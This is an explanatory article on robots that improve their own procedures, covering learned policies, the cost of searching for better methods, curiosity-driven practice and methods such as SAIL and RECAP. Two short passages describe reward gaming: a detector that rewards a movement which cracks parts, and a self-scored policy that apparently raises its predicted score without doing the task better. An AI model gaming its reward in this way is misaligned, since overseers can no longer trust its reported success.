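# Robots that improve their own procedures and redesign the tasks they are given

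## What does it mean for a robot to improve its own procedure?

A self-improving robot uses the results of its own work to change its procedure. The procedure is the set of steps, motions, tools and checks it uses to do a job, whether they are stored in program code or in a neural network. This research is part of robot learning, and parts of it are old. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, goes back to Pinto and Gupta, whose robot learned to grasp in 2016 from tens of thousands of real attempts. More recently, language models have begun to write a robot's program, or the code that trains it, and to revise that code based on how the robot performed. Most of the evidence so far comes from robot arms that handle objects in laboratories and simulators.

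The example from here on is a factory robot arm that packs parts into boxes. The arm and its figures are imaginary. It packs 2,000 boxes a day at 30 seconds each, which takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. Occasionally it drops a part or jams one against the rim of a box, and a worker comes over to fix the problem.

### Programs and policies

This arm conventionally runs a fixed program. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), defines a task program in its draft robotics vocabulary as a "set of instructions for motion and auxiliary functions" for a specific task. A task programmer prepares it and may push the arm by hand through the positions it should take, or steer it there with a hand-held control unit. The arm then replays the sequence. One standard measure of its performance is pose repeatability, which is how closely the positions it reaches agree when it receives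 the same command repeatedly. An arm with perfect repeatability would pack the last box of the day exactly as it packed the first. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in factories in 2025 (*Press Releases*, 2026).

Some programs allow for a little variation. For example, a camera finds the part, and the program shifts the grasp by a few millimetres to match. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) places these programs one level above fixed trajectories in its ranking of control methods. The higher levels are, in order, controllers that learn a single task, broadly trained models that engineers can adapt to many tasks, and models that would take on a new job from an instruction alone.

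The learned controllers on this ladder are policies. A policy turns what the robot senses at each moment (camera images, joint angles, perhaps force readings) into its next movement. The simplest way to get one is to record demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through the task, and train a neural network to reproduce the movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a general-purpose policy that takes camera images and a written instruction such as "put the black part in the left slot" and outputs robot movements. These models are still some way from routine factory use. Kube and colleagues, with help from a language model, rated 324 general robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria.

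A test by the carmaker BMW and the Swiss start-up mimic robotics gives an idea of how much work it takes to teach a policy. In the test, described in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot had a job similar to the packing arm's, picking soft foam strut covers out of a bin and placing them in order in a row of slots. To record a demonstration, an operator guides the robot through the motions while cameras film the scene and the system logs the movements. As MoveTheNeedle.news noted in *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026), the robot, the parts and the fixtures must all be available throughout, which is much of what makes recording expensive.

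The BMW policy succeeded in 45% of 40 attempts after one hour of demonstrations, 77.5% after two hours and 95% after eight. It did not improve further with 32 hours, scoring 92.5%, which is one fewer success out of 40 and well within chance. π0.5, an established vision-language-action model, reached 82.5% with the same 32 hours.

The hour counts leave out most of the teaching. The underlying model had already learned from 295.8 hours of recordings of 31 industrial tasks, including the strut covers. In 218.9 of those hours, people operated robots by remote control, and in the rest they did the work themselves while wearing cameras. The tests were also run in a dedicated cell with uniform lighting and background, which are easier conditions than those on a production line. On a harder job, clipping a flexible cable along a door panel, the policy succeeded in 61% of attempts. Chisari and colleagues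 call the collection of task-specific data the dominant cost of deploying learned policies in factories today.

### Why repetition alone changes nothing

A person who packed 2,000 boxes a day would get better at it within a week, but the arm would not under either kind of control.

A fixed program doesn't improve with repetition because its instructions stay the same and don't refer to what happened in earlier runs. A policy is learned, but the learning ends when training ends. However many times the arm runs the policy after that, the numbers in the network don't change. In BMW's tests, none of the attempts altered the policy.

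A policy that imitates people also can't perform better than the recorded demonstrations it learned from, as *π*0.6* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, notes. In practice it often does worse, because small errors compound. If the packing arm's gripper drifts slightly to one side of a part, and no demonstrator ever drifted that way, the recordings contain no movement for getting back, and the next movement may carry the gripper further off. *CoachSI* (2026) reports that policies in simulated household tasks almost never recover on their own once they have stalled.

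A policy can recover within one attempt, for example by grasping again after a slip. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not count this as improvement, since the benefit ends with the attempt. The packing arm improves only if something that happens while it packs one box permanently changes how it packs later ones.

Training on the saved recordings is the obvious remedy, but the results are sometimes disappointing. Luo and colleagues cite work in which training on data that robots gathered themselves brought modest gains that levelled off, and in some cases made performance worse. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) notes that retraining during use may also produce a version that performs worse than the current one. The system it describes therefore tests each new version, including on skills the robot already had, before replacing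 the old one.

### What a robot needs in order to learn from its attempts

Reinforcement learning is the main method for turning a robot's attempts at a task into better behaviour. Each attempt from start to finish, called a rollout, gets a score, called the reward. Training then makes the movements that led to high rewards more likely. For the packing arm, the reward might be 1 for a box with every part in place and 0 for anything else. Because the reward depends on the result, it can favour a movement that no demonstrator made. *π*0.6* combined this practice with corrections from people, and the robot became more reliable and faster. It assembled boxes that a factory then used for packaging.

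The score comes from a success detector or, where there is none, from a person. A success detector is the sensor check, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, such as a scale under the box or a camera with a model that recognises a full box. A reset then returns the scene to a starting state so that the robot can try again. On a packing line, the conveyor does part of this by taking the full box away and bringing an empty one, but it can't retrieve a part that has rolled under the table.

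A robot can also improve without changes to any neural network. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs over many steps, and it can edit the packing arm's program much as a programmer would. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), the language models stay fixed while the system builds up a set of robot programs, a shared library of skills, and a record of past experiments and why they failed. These are part of the harness, which is everything around the learned models that shapes what the robot does, including prompts, memory, tools and control code. Some researchers now put a general coding agent directly in charge of a robot. *LEAF* (2026) tests six models this way, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each in the standard harness it uses for office programming. Each model gets up to three attempts at a task and keeps a memory of the earlier ones.

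### Five kinds of change

"Improvement" covers several different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

| Kind of change | What it could look like on the packing arm |
|---|---|
| The same method, done faster | Shorter pauses and smoother paths bring a box down from 30 seconds to 27 |
| The same method, done more reliably | The arm notices a slipping part and tightens its grip, and failed boxes fall from 40 a day to 20 |
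| A different method for the same result | The arm slides each part down the wall of the box until it drops into place, where it used to line the part up in the air |
| Changed steps, tools or layout | The parts bin moves closer, a suction cup replaces the gripper, or the arm fills two boxes at a time |
| A changed way of learning | The arm practises mainly the grasps it tends to miss, or training uses a stricter check of the finished box |

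Small gains in speed are worth having for an arm that handles 2,000 boxes a day, since saving three seconds a box saves 100 minutes. A supervisor might hardly notice the change, because the arm is still doing the same thing. A different method is easier to notice, but it is harder to find because refining the old movement won't lead to it. Changes to steps, tools or layout affect more than the arm. If the robot moves a parts bin, for example, the person who refills it may have reasons for wanting it where it was.

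Unlike other changes, a change to how a robot learns doesn't immediately make it better at a task such as packing boxes, but it can make later changes more effective. Luo and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a robot that lets objects slip. Training the grasp under a fixed penalty for slipping improves the robot's behaviour, whereas a search that revises the penalty changes how the robot learns, which further grasp training can't do. They discuss two systems that make this second kind of change. In Eureka, a language model rewrites the reward code after seeing the results of training in simulation, and in ENPIRE, coding agents modify the training software based on experiments with real robots. When such changes repeatedly improve the process of improvement itself, researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

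The same fault can call for different changes depending on its cause, and an observer who sees only the fault cannot tell which change is needed. Suppose a packing arm keeps missing one awkward part. Its policy may never have learned the movement that would rescue the grasp, in which case it needs retraining. Or its learned model of contact may wrongly predict a firm hold from a light touch, and that prediction needs correcting first. The arm may also have solved this problem last month and kept no record, in which case a skill library, which stores solutions for later use, would have been enough. If every repair so far has been of the wrong sort, the fault lies in how the system chooses its repairs. Luo and colleagues use nearly this example to distinguish the places where a robot can keep what it has learned.

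### What "without being told how" means

If a person tells the packing arm to slide the part down the wall of the box, the person has improved the procedure. For the robot to improve it, the person gives it a goal and limits but not a method. The goal might be that every box holds its six parts undamaged and that the lid closes. The limits might cap the force on a part and keep the arm inside its fence. The robot then works out whether to slide the parts in, drop them in or turn the box on its side.

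Even then, people usually supply the goal, the measure of success, the tools the robot may use, and permission to put a new method to work. In *PyRUA-REAL*, the function that scores the robot's attempts exists before any improvement begins. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots learn together from their own movements, but human operators label each outcome and reset the scene. Zhou and colleagues find that, across the field, robots carry out more and more tasks by themselves, while people collect and review the data, diagnose unfamiliar failures, design the training, and make the final choice of update.

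The two reviews differ on how much of this help a robot can receive before the improvement no longer counts as its own. Zhou and colleagues put a system at the bottom of their scale, with robots that keep no changes at all, if its lasting changes depend on people stepping in or labelling outcomes during improvement. Luo and colleagues let people keep providing demonstrations, corrections, resets and approval, and ask whether experience changed the robot. This looser definition seems more useful for a factory, where nobody would want the arm to approve its own changes, but using it means saying each time who did what. The 96 robots supplied the movements, but people judged every attempt and tidied up after it, so it would be incomplete to say that the robots taught themselves.

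### Why trials on hardware differ from trials in software

A coding agent that improves ordinary software can run a thousand versions at once, test each automatically and discard the failures. The packing arm can make only one attempt at a time, and each takes 30 seconds. Suppose engineers compare a new grasp with the old one by trying each 200 times. The test takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, a fifth of the arm's working day. If the old grasp fails 2% of the time and the new one 1%, they can expect about four failures against two, which is far too few to tell which grasp is better.

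Trials also change the robot being tested. Gripper pads wear and cameras drift out of calibration, so the second method tested runs on a slightly different arm. A failed attempt may leave parts scattered where only a person can reach them. The robot's sensors also capture only part of what happened. If a part looks well seated from above but has cracked underneath, the detector records a success, and training then reinforces the movement that cracked it.

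After a bad trial, engineers can quickly restore an earlier version of the robot's software, but as Luo and colleagues observe, that doesn't repair a damaged object. It also doesn't straighten a bent gripper or undo an injury to someone working nearby.

Simulators avoid most of these problems, and most of the comparisons that Luo and colleagues review were run in them. But simulators only approximate contact, and packing depends largely on contact. A soft part can catch on a cardboard edge, or two parts can wedge against each other on the way down. Even if a method packs every simulated box, researchers still have to test it on the real arm, where each try takes 30 seconds.

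## When is it worth stopping to look for a better method?

A robot arm that spends an hour trying new ways to pack a box could have packed 120 boxes in that time with its current method. The search is worthwhile if the new method later saves more time than the search took.

Let C be the robot time spent searching, p the chance that the search finds a better method, and s the seconds that method would save on each cycle. Over the next n cycles a successful search saves n × s seconds, so the expected saving is n × p × s. Setting this equal to C gives the break-even number of repetitions:

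n = C / (p × s)

Suppose the packing arm would need 6 hours (21,600 seconds) for a search with an even chance of saving 4 seconds a box. The expected saving is 2 seconds a box, so the search breaks even after 10,800 boxes, or 5.4 days of packing. If the customer is switching to a different box in three days, the arm should keep using its current method. If ten identical arms can all use the result, together they pack 10,800 boxes in about half a day.

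These are averages. A search that succeeds pays for itself after 5,400 boxes, and one that fails never does.

A search also takes more than robot time. Luo and colleagues count resets, supervision and wear for every candidate a robot tries. If broken parts, gripper wear and a worker's attention are each equivalent to an hour of the arm's time, C rises to 9 hours and the break-even point to 16,200 boxes, or 8.1 days. But the arm is idle for 7 hours and 20 minutes a day, so a six-hour search can run then without reducing packing time, which leaves only the other three hours to recover.

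The saving s must also account for time lost to failures. If each failed box stops the line for five minutes, a method that raises failures from 2% to 3% adds an average of 3 seconds a box. This reduces the saving from 4 seconds to 1, so the original six-hour search now takes 43,200 boxes to break even.

### Deciding when to give up

The formula assumes that the length of the search is fixed in advance, but the arm can stop after any hour, and each hour without success makes it less likely that a better method exists. Suppose there is an even chance that a method saving 4 seconds exists and, if it does, the arm has an even chance of finding it in each hour of searching.

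| Hour of search | Chance of finding the method in that hour | Boxes needed to repay that hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 18 | 16,200 |

With 10,000 boxes left to pack, the arm should stop looking for a better method after the third hour. The hours it has already spent searching matter only as evidence of what another hour would achieve.

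Computer scientists call this judgement metareasoning, or reasoning about how much reasoning to do. Russell and Wefald set out the theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in a decision from computing further, minus a penalty for the extra computation. When no further computation has a positive value, the machine should stop and act.

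*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves a limit on how long the search for a better method should take. On average, the best policy spends no more time on computation than perfect information would save. For the packing arm, perfect information would mean learning instantly whether the better method exists. If 10,000 boxes are left and there is an even chance of a method that saves 4 seconds a box, that information would save an average of 20,000 seconds. The search should therefore last no more than about five and a half hours on average, though an individual search can run longer.

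The table is based on looking only one hour ahead, which works there because the odds get steadily worse. Hay and colleagues point out that in other cases this shortcut ends the search too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. If sliding parts down the wall of the box works only once the arm has also learned to tilt the box, an hour spent on either skill alone looks wasted. However, the computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best possible sequence of computations is intractable, and describes short-sighted rules that still do better than no metareasoning.

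A robot also has to choose where to search for a better method. If it searches during working hours, it faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because each attempt at something new takes the place of a method known to work. The standard mathematical model of this trade-off is the bandit problem, in which every trial is a real action with real consequences. Hay and colleagues contrast it with metareasoning, where trials are simulations and a bad action usually takes no more computation to simulate than a good one. The packing arm can run both kinds of trial. A clumsy grasp uses a little computing time in a simulator but might crush a part on the line, so the simulator is the better place to try ideas that will probably fail.

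### Learning progress, or a formal kind of boredom

All of these calculations need an estimate of p, which nobody knows in advance. A robot's recent rate of improvement gives some indication of p, and researchers have used that rate to direct learning since the early 1990s.

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) starts from a program that learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. An earlier version rewarded the program for finding situations it predicted badly. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the program moved on, which Schmidhuber described as getting bored. But random events stay unpredictable, so the program would keep getting rewards for noise it could never learn to predict.

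The 1991 version rewards improvement instead. At each step the reward is

r = r_ext + Δc

where r_ext is any reward from the task itself and Δc is the change in how reliable the program's predictions are. A situation that the program has mastered brings almost no reward, and neither does one that it can't learn. In a simulated world of 100 states, some of which responded at random, prediction error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

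In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner applied the idea to a physical robot on a baby's play mat. They warn that a robot seeking out prediction errors might keep running into a wall, because it can't predict the bounce. Measuring progress can also mislead, because a robot's average error drops when it switches from a hard activity to an easy one, even if it has learned nothing. Their method therefore compares errors only between similar situations. The robot began with things that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those with nothing to learn.

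Rewarding a robot for learning progress is a form of intrinsic motivation, because the reward comes from learning itself rather than from an outside task. Suppose a packing arm's success rate has stayed at 99% for one grasp and 40% for a grasp on a transparent part over the past week, while its rate for a third grasp has risen from 60% to 75%. Learning progress favours practising the third. The grasp stuck at 40% is a candidate for a different method, since more practice isn't helping, but the lack of progress doesn't show whether a better method exists. Learning progress also doesn't measure usefulness, so an arm that followed it alone could spend the night learning to spin a box on one corner.

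### Choosing what to practise for a job

The robot in *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) practises its skills when it has no goal to pursue. It starts with skills such as picking, placing and sweeping, and practice adjusts settings such as where to grasp or how fast to sweep. For each skill, the software estimates the current success rate, predicts the rate after one more round of practice, and calculates how much the change would help with the kinds of goals people have set so far. The robot then practises the skill with the largest predicted benefit.

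A robot that simply practises its weakest skill may waste time on one that is impossible or irrelevant. In one test, the robot had to put a ball on a slanted table, but the ball always rolled off. Practice at placing the ball directly on the table would not have helped. The solution was to place a ring on the part of the table that wasn't slippery and put the ball inside the ring.

On a real four-legged Spot robot with an arm, success at the ball task rose from 0 to 80% after 240 practice steps. On a second task, putting toys in a bin, it rose from 53% to 93% after 120 steps and stayed there. Each figure comes from only 15 test tasks, three in each of five training runs, and each run took one to three hours. What the robot practised also depended on its goal. In simulation, a robot that had to put away two toys practised sweeping them into the bin together. With only one toy, it practised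 dropping the toy in and never practised sweeping.

A robot that looks only one practice round ahead can still miss a better plan. In *Deliberate Practice*, Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026) at Brown University and Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories worked out how to divide a fixed number of practice attempts among skills. Adrien (2026) reported on their robot, which chooses which skills to practice, in *Un robot qui choisit lui-même son apprentissage*, published in September on the French site Techno-Science.

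In one example, a robot has 20 practice attempts to divide among three skills. Each skill succeeds 10% of the time at first and gains 10 percentage points per attempt. One skill earns a reward of 1 on its own, while the other two earn 4 when used in sequence. Practising the single skill once raises its expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2, but practising either of the others once raises the expected reward of the sequence only from 0.04 to 0.08. A short-sighted robot therefore keeps practising the single skill and ends up with a reward of 1. It could have reached 4 with 18 attempts, nine on each of the other two skills.

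Deliberate Practice plans for the whole practice budget at once. It predicts how quickly each skill will improve, then uses optimisation software to choose the practice and plan that together give the highest expected reward. In a test on a real robot arm, toasting bread earned a reward of 1 and required learning one new skill, while microwaving oatmeal earned 2 and required learning two. With 30 practice attempts the robot learned to make toast, and with 60 it learned to make oatmeal. In a simulated tidying task, the short-sighted methods kept practising the easiest plan whatever the budget.

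The mathematical guarantee holds only if the predicted learning rates are right. Vats and colleagues warn that if the starting estimates are too optimistic, the robot may practise for a plan it can't master within the budget. The packing arm has the same problem with p.

### FIND: practising whatever the scene allows

Both of these systems start with a detailed description of each skill, including when the robot can use it and what it should achieve. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, instead used a vision-language model, which reads images and text, to direct the practice of a general-purpose robot policy. Their system, FIND, ran on a real arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The eight tasks form four pairs, and the tasks in each pair undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. After most attempts, successful or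 not, the robot has another task to practise, so nobody has to reset the table each time.

Before each attempt, the model identifies which tasks from a fixed list are possible with what is on the table. FIND then picks one at random, favouring those with low success over the last 20 attempts. A task with 40% success gets a weight of 0.6 and one with 90% gets 0.1, so the robot picks the weaker task six times as often when both are possible. Mastered tasks keep a minimum weight so that the robot still attempts them in case performance slips. After the attempt, the model judges whether it succeeded by comparing images from before and after. This judgement updates the task's success rate and serves as the reward for reinforcement learning, which trains a small network to correct the policy's movements.

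Fang and colleagues tested their chosen model, GPT-5.6 Terra, against human labels. It picked possible tasks correctly in 96 of 100 scenes and judged success correctly in all 100 pairs of images, which was accurate enough for both jobs.

Average success over the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. People judged these results independently of the model, using 20 attempts at each task in each of five training runs. When the researchers removed the preference for weak tasks, improvement was markedly slower, which is fairly direct evidence that the choice of which tasks to practice mattered.

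In one representative run, the robot made 456 attempts in 6 hours, and people had to rearrange the scene 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it couldn't separate objects, and in two an object was out of reach. If each recovery takes two minutes, the 30 recoveries take an hour of a worker's time, the same as in the packing example. But the worker also has to stay nearby, because the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

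FIND favors tasks that the policy performs poorly, which resembles the strategy that Kumar and colleagues warn against. It works here partly because people chose the tasks. The policy had already learned all eight from 400 demonstrations, so none was hopeless, and FIND doesn't have to rank them by usefulness. On a factory's full list of jobs, a robot following the same rule could spend the night on a part that the factory packs twice a year.

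### Who makes the decision today

In most published systems, a person starts the search for a better method and sets the goal. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes coding agents that worked on a robot's software for 123 rounds over several weeks. The agents diagnosed failures and wrote or installed what was missing, but the researchers had chosen their task, putting condiments on the top shelf of a simulated fridge. People also set the goal in ENPIRE.

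Some robots choose for themselves within limits. The robot on the play mat chose its own activities, but it had no job to interrupt. Kumar's robot comes closer to deciding when to look for a better method. It practises whenever it has no goal to pursue, and practice can lead it to a different plan, as with the ring and the ball. However, its designers decided that it should practise in its free time. Deliberate Practice takes the practice budget as given, and FIND practises until someone stops it.

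None of these experiments shows a robot deciding, unprompted and during ordinary work, to look for a better method. The packing arm could easily do the arithmetic. It could measure its own cycle times and failures, but it would also need the number of boxes remaining, which is in the factory's order system, and a reasonable estimate of p. A simple test would be to give a robot two equally slow jobs, one ending tomorrow and one continuing for a year, and let it decide whether to look for a better method for either.

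## How does a robot get faster and more reliable at a method it already has?

Imitation can teach a robot a method, but it doesn't train the robot to improve on its teacher. Training scores a policy on how closely its movements match the recorded ones, not on how long the job took or whether it worked. If the person who taught the packing arm paused for a second above each part, a policy that skips the pause scores worse, although it packs faster.

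People often demonstrate tasks slowly because they are taking care to avoid errors, as *VOLT* (2026) notes. This limits the speed a robot can learn from them, and demonstrations limit its skill in a similar way. *KinetIQ Ascend*, the company Humanoid's account of how it trains its humanoid robots, points out that a policy trained only on good behaviour learns almost nothing about what not to do. The operator may also have seen the scene from another angle, or remembered something the policy has no record of. The policy can then learn to rely on a visible detail that happened to coincide with the right movement, and fail when the two no longer occur together.

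### Running the same movements faster

The simplest way for a robot to work faster than its teacher is to play the policy's movements back at a higher speed. But the gripper still takes just as long to close, so the arm may pull away before the gripper has hold of the part. The arm also follows its commands less closely when it moves faster, which takes it into positions that the demonstrations never covered.

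Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, describe a system from Georgia Tech that tackles these problems together. It works with policies that plan a short batch of positions, carry out part of the batch, then look at the scene again and plan the next. SAIL makes four changes:

1. It trains the policy on the positions the arm actually reached in the demonstrations. Most policies learn the positions the operator commanded, but the arm trails behind those by an amount that changes with speed. A stiffer controller then follows the reached positions closely.
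2. It keeps each batch consistent with the one before. Two batches planned a moment apart may take different routes, and switching between them at speed makes the arm jerk. SAIL steers each new batch towards the tail of the old one, unless the arm has strayed so far that the old plan is a poor guide.
3. It slows down for delicate work. Software marks the stretches of a demonstration where the path is intricate, and the policy learns to recognise them. SAIL can also slow down whenever the gripper is about to open or close.
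4. It allows for computing time. The arm carries out the rest of the old batch while the policy computes a new one. If the delay is 0.2 seconds and ten movements remain, each must last at least 0.02 seconds, or the arm will run out of commands and stop.

In simulation, SAIL lifted a block almost four times as fast as the demonstrations and never failed. It was only 1.2 times as fast at fitting a square nut over a peg, which needs more precision. It succeeded at this 86% of the time, compared with 83% for the policy at its original speed and 55% for simple fast playback.

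On two real robot platforms, SAIL completed seven tasks at 1.8 to 3.2 times the demonstrated speed. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts at packing chicken, compared with four for simple fast playback, but in only three of ten at folding a cloth. Each figure comes from just ten attempts. The tests on real robots compared SAIL only with fast playback, not with the policy at its original speed, so they don't show how much the extra speed reduced reliability.

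The 3.2-fold speedup came from wiping a board, the only task where SAIL succeeded less often than fast playback. SAIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and fast playback in nine. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the stiff controller works poorly during sustained contact. SAIL corrects for how the arm behaves at high speed, but not for how objects behave. In one simulated task, the fast-moving arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace.

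Other methods alter the recordings before training. VOLT finds the segments a robot can safely speed up and removes some of their recorded positions, which made policies up to 2.57 times faster at similar success rates. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) observes that most such methods take their target speed from robot data, with no outside reference for how fast a task should go. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) uses the pace of human movement as that reference. On 120 simulated tasks, its policy ran 2.4 times faster with 52% less jerk, or abrupt change in acceleration, than a policy sped up evenly.

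Engineers have a much older method for an arm that repeats exactly the same motion. Iterative learning control, in use since the 1980s, records how far the arm strayed from its intended path at each instant and adjusts the command for that instant in the next run. In its simplest form,

u_next(t) = u(t) + L × e(t)

where u(t) is the command at time t, e(t) is the error at that time, and L sets how strongly to correct it. If the packing arm swings 2 mm wide at a corner and each correction removes half the error, the next two runs are 1 mm and 0.5 mm wide. The errors that come with speed are nearly the same in every run, so the arm can learn to move faster without losing accuracy. But the method needs a fixed path and the same starting point each time. It is little help with parts that lie at a different angle in every bin.

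### Practice with a reward

Unlike SAIL and iterative learning control, RECAP takes account of whether an attempt succeeded, for example whether the part ended up in the box. Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train *π*0.6*. A person labels each of the robot's attempts a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over partway through to correct a mistake.

The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. The total is therefore highest when the robot succeeds quickly. RECAP calculates two quantities from these rewards.

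The value of a situation is the total reward the robot can expect from that point on. If the attempt is going well, the value is the negative of the number of steps left. A neural network learns to predict the value from the camera images and the instruction.

The advantage of a movement is how much better things turned out than the value predicted:

advantage = reward during the movement + value afterwards − value before

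Suppose the packing arm is about 100 steps from finishing, so the value is −100. Ten steps later, the network predicts that 80 remain. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the arm made twenty steps' worth of progress in ten. If the part had slipped and the prediction had risen to 110 steps, the advantage would have been −10 − 110 + 100 = −20.

RECAP then adds a text label to the policy's input. The label is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Movements from human corrections always get the positive label. The policy trains on both good and bad movements and learns which go with each label. When the robot is working, the label is always positive, so the policy produces the kind of movement that went better than expected. The cycle can then repeat with the improved policy.

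The labels let training use every attempt. An older method, which gives poor movements little weight, reached a reasonable success rate on the same laundry data, but the resulting policy was much slower.

Physical Intelligence measured throughput, or successful completions per hour, on four tasks. It started with a policy that had already learned each task from demonstrations, so the gains below come from practice and corrections on the robot.

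| Task | Time limit | Result of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and labelling |

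The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that a robot's own attempts can make it faster, because nobody corrected the robots during practice. Four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly made the robots faster. Corrections would probably have helped less with speed, since even expert operators can't reliably make a robot faster overall by stepping in.

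Box assembly needed more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones per round. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so judging the method after one round would have favored the old policy.

These figures don't fully separate speed from reliability, because an attempt that runs over its time limit counts as a failure. Most failures in box assembly happened this way, so a faster policy would also have scored as more reliable.

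RECAP can also target a single fault. In another test, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a position from which the policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

### Small corrections to a frozen policy

RECAP retrains the entire policy, which has nearly five billion adjustable numbers. Residual reinforcement learning leaves the policy frozen and trains a much smaller network to correct it:

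movement = frozen policy's movement + learned correction

If the packing arm's policy moves the gripper 10 mm to the left but the part tends to be slightly further left, the small correction network might learn to add 1 mm. Its corrections start close to zero, so the robot begins practising with behaviour that already mostly works. FIND, the system that practises whatever the scene allows, trains a network like this.

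*RL Token* (2026) uses a looser version of the idea. A small network receives the frozen model's proposed movement and a compressed summary of how that model represents the scene, then outputs its own movement. Training penalises it for departing from the proposal. Within a few hours of practice, robots became faster and more reliable on every task tested. In one of the most dexterous steps, they could work faster than experts operating them remotely. *SpeedTuning* (2026) also adds a light layer of reinforcement learning to an existing policy, specifically to make it faster.

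A robot may need this help for only a few seconds of a task. *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) leaves a general vision-language-action model in control by default and trains small specialist networks for the precise phases. During training, people took over when a specialist got stuck, and the specialist learned from those corrections too. Another network determines when to switch between the general model and a specialist. At each switch, the system discards any queued movements, because the previous controller planned them for an earlier view of the scene. In real-world trials of picking up a connector and plugging it in, the robot succeeded 65.7% of the time, against 8.6% for the baseline.

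### Scoring and correcting attempts automatically

In RECAP, a person has to judge every attempt. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, automated this by training a model on demonstrations to predict both the next movement and the number of steps left until the goal. The reward is the decrease in predicted steps. If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 37, the reward is 3. If the robot drops the part and the prediction jumps from 40 to 60, the reward is −20. An attempt counts as a success when the model predicts that almost no steps remain. A frozen copy of the model does the scoring while another copy controls the robot and learns.

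The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on real robots that push blocks around a table. One person watched three or four robots at once and stepped in only to retrieve fallen blocks or to shuffle the blocks on any table that hadn't been shuffled for five minutes. In about 20 hours, the robots' success rate rose from about 63% to between 87% and 88%.

Policies trained on 20% of the available demonstrations started at almost the same success rate as policies trained on 80%. Practice raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points in both cases, and took only about 3% as many attempts as there were demonstrations of that task in the full set.

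The predictions are limited by what the cameras show. In a simulated task of pushing a peg into a socket, no camera showed whether the peg was fully in, so the researchers added the simulator's check to the reward. Success also sometimes peaked and then fell as training continued, possibly because the policy was raising its predicted score without doing the task better. Someone still has to measure success separately and decide when to stop training.

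A failed attempt shows which movements to avoid, but not what would have worked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, generate the missing answer with a method called Dynamics-Guided Action Correction. They first train three models on videos of people handling objects: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts what a movement will do to the scene, and a value model that estimates progress towards success. For each moment in a failed attempt, the method then:

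1. finds a moment from a successful attempt that looks similar and is about as far along;
2. generates several alternative movements, blending what the policy would do in the two situations;
3. predicts the result of each with the dynamics model;
4. picks the one with the highest predicted value and trains the policy to make that movement next time.

For each of seven real tasks, the robot started with 25 demonstrations and then made two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scene and labelled the outcomes but never showed the robot a correction. Average success rose from 40% to 81%.

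On five of the tasks, Chen and colleagues also trained a policy on the same recorded attempts without the generated corrections. It reached 62.7%, compared with 85.3% with the corrections, so the corrections account for much of the gain. Another test put the robot back into 30 situations where it had failed and had it carry out the proposed movements directly. The top-ranked correction succeeded in 19 cases, the middle-ranked in 10 and the lowest-ranked in one. The models' rankings were informative, but even the top-ranked correction failed about a third of the time.

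### What companies report from production work

Most figures on robots practising factory jobs come from the companies that make the robots. According to The Robot Report, the Chinese company AgiBot has said that reinforcement learning cuts the training time for a new skill from weeks to minutes and maintains a 100% completion rate over extended operation. Rocking Robots' *AgiBot deploys reinforcement learning in industrial robotics pilot* describes AgiBot's trial with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer as a pilot under near-production conditions.

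In April, AGIBOT (2026) announced that several of its robots were working on Longcheer's live tablet production lines. Eight of them ran around the clock there from 23 to 28 June, loading and moving parts to within 1 mm, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). A well-made fixed program might have done as well, so these figures don't show how much of the robots' performance came from practice.

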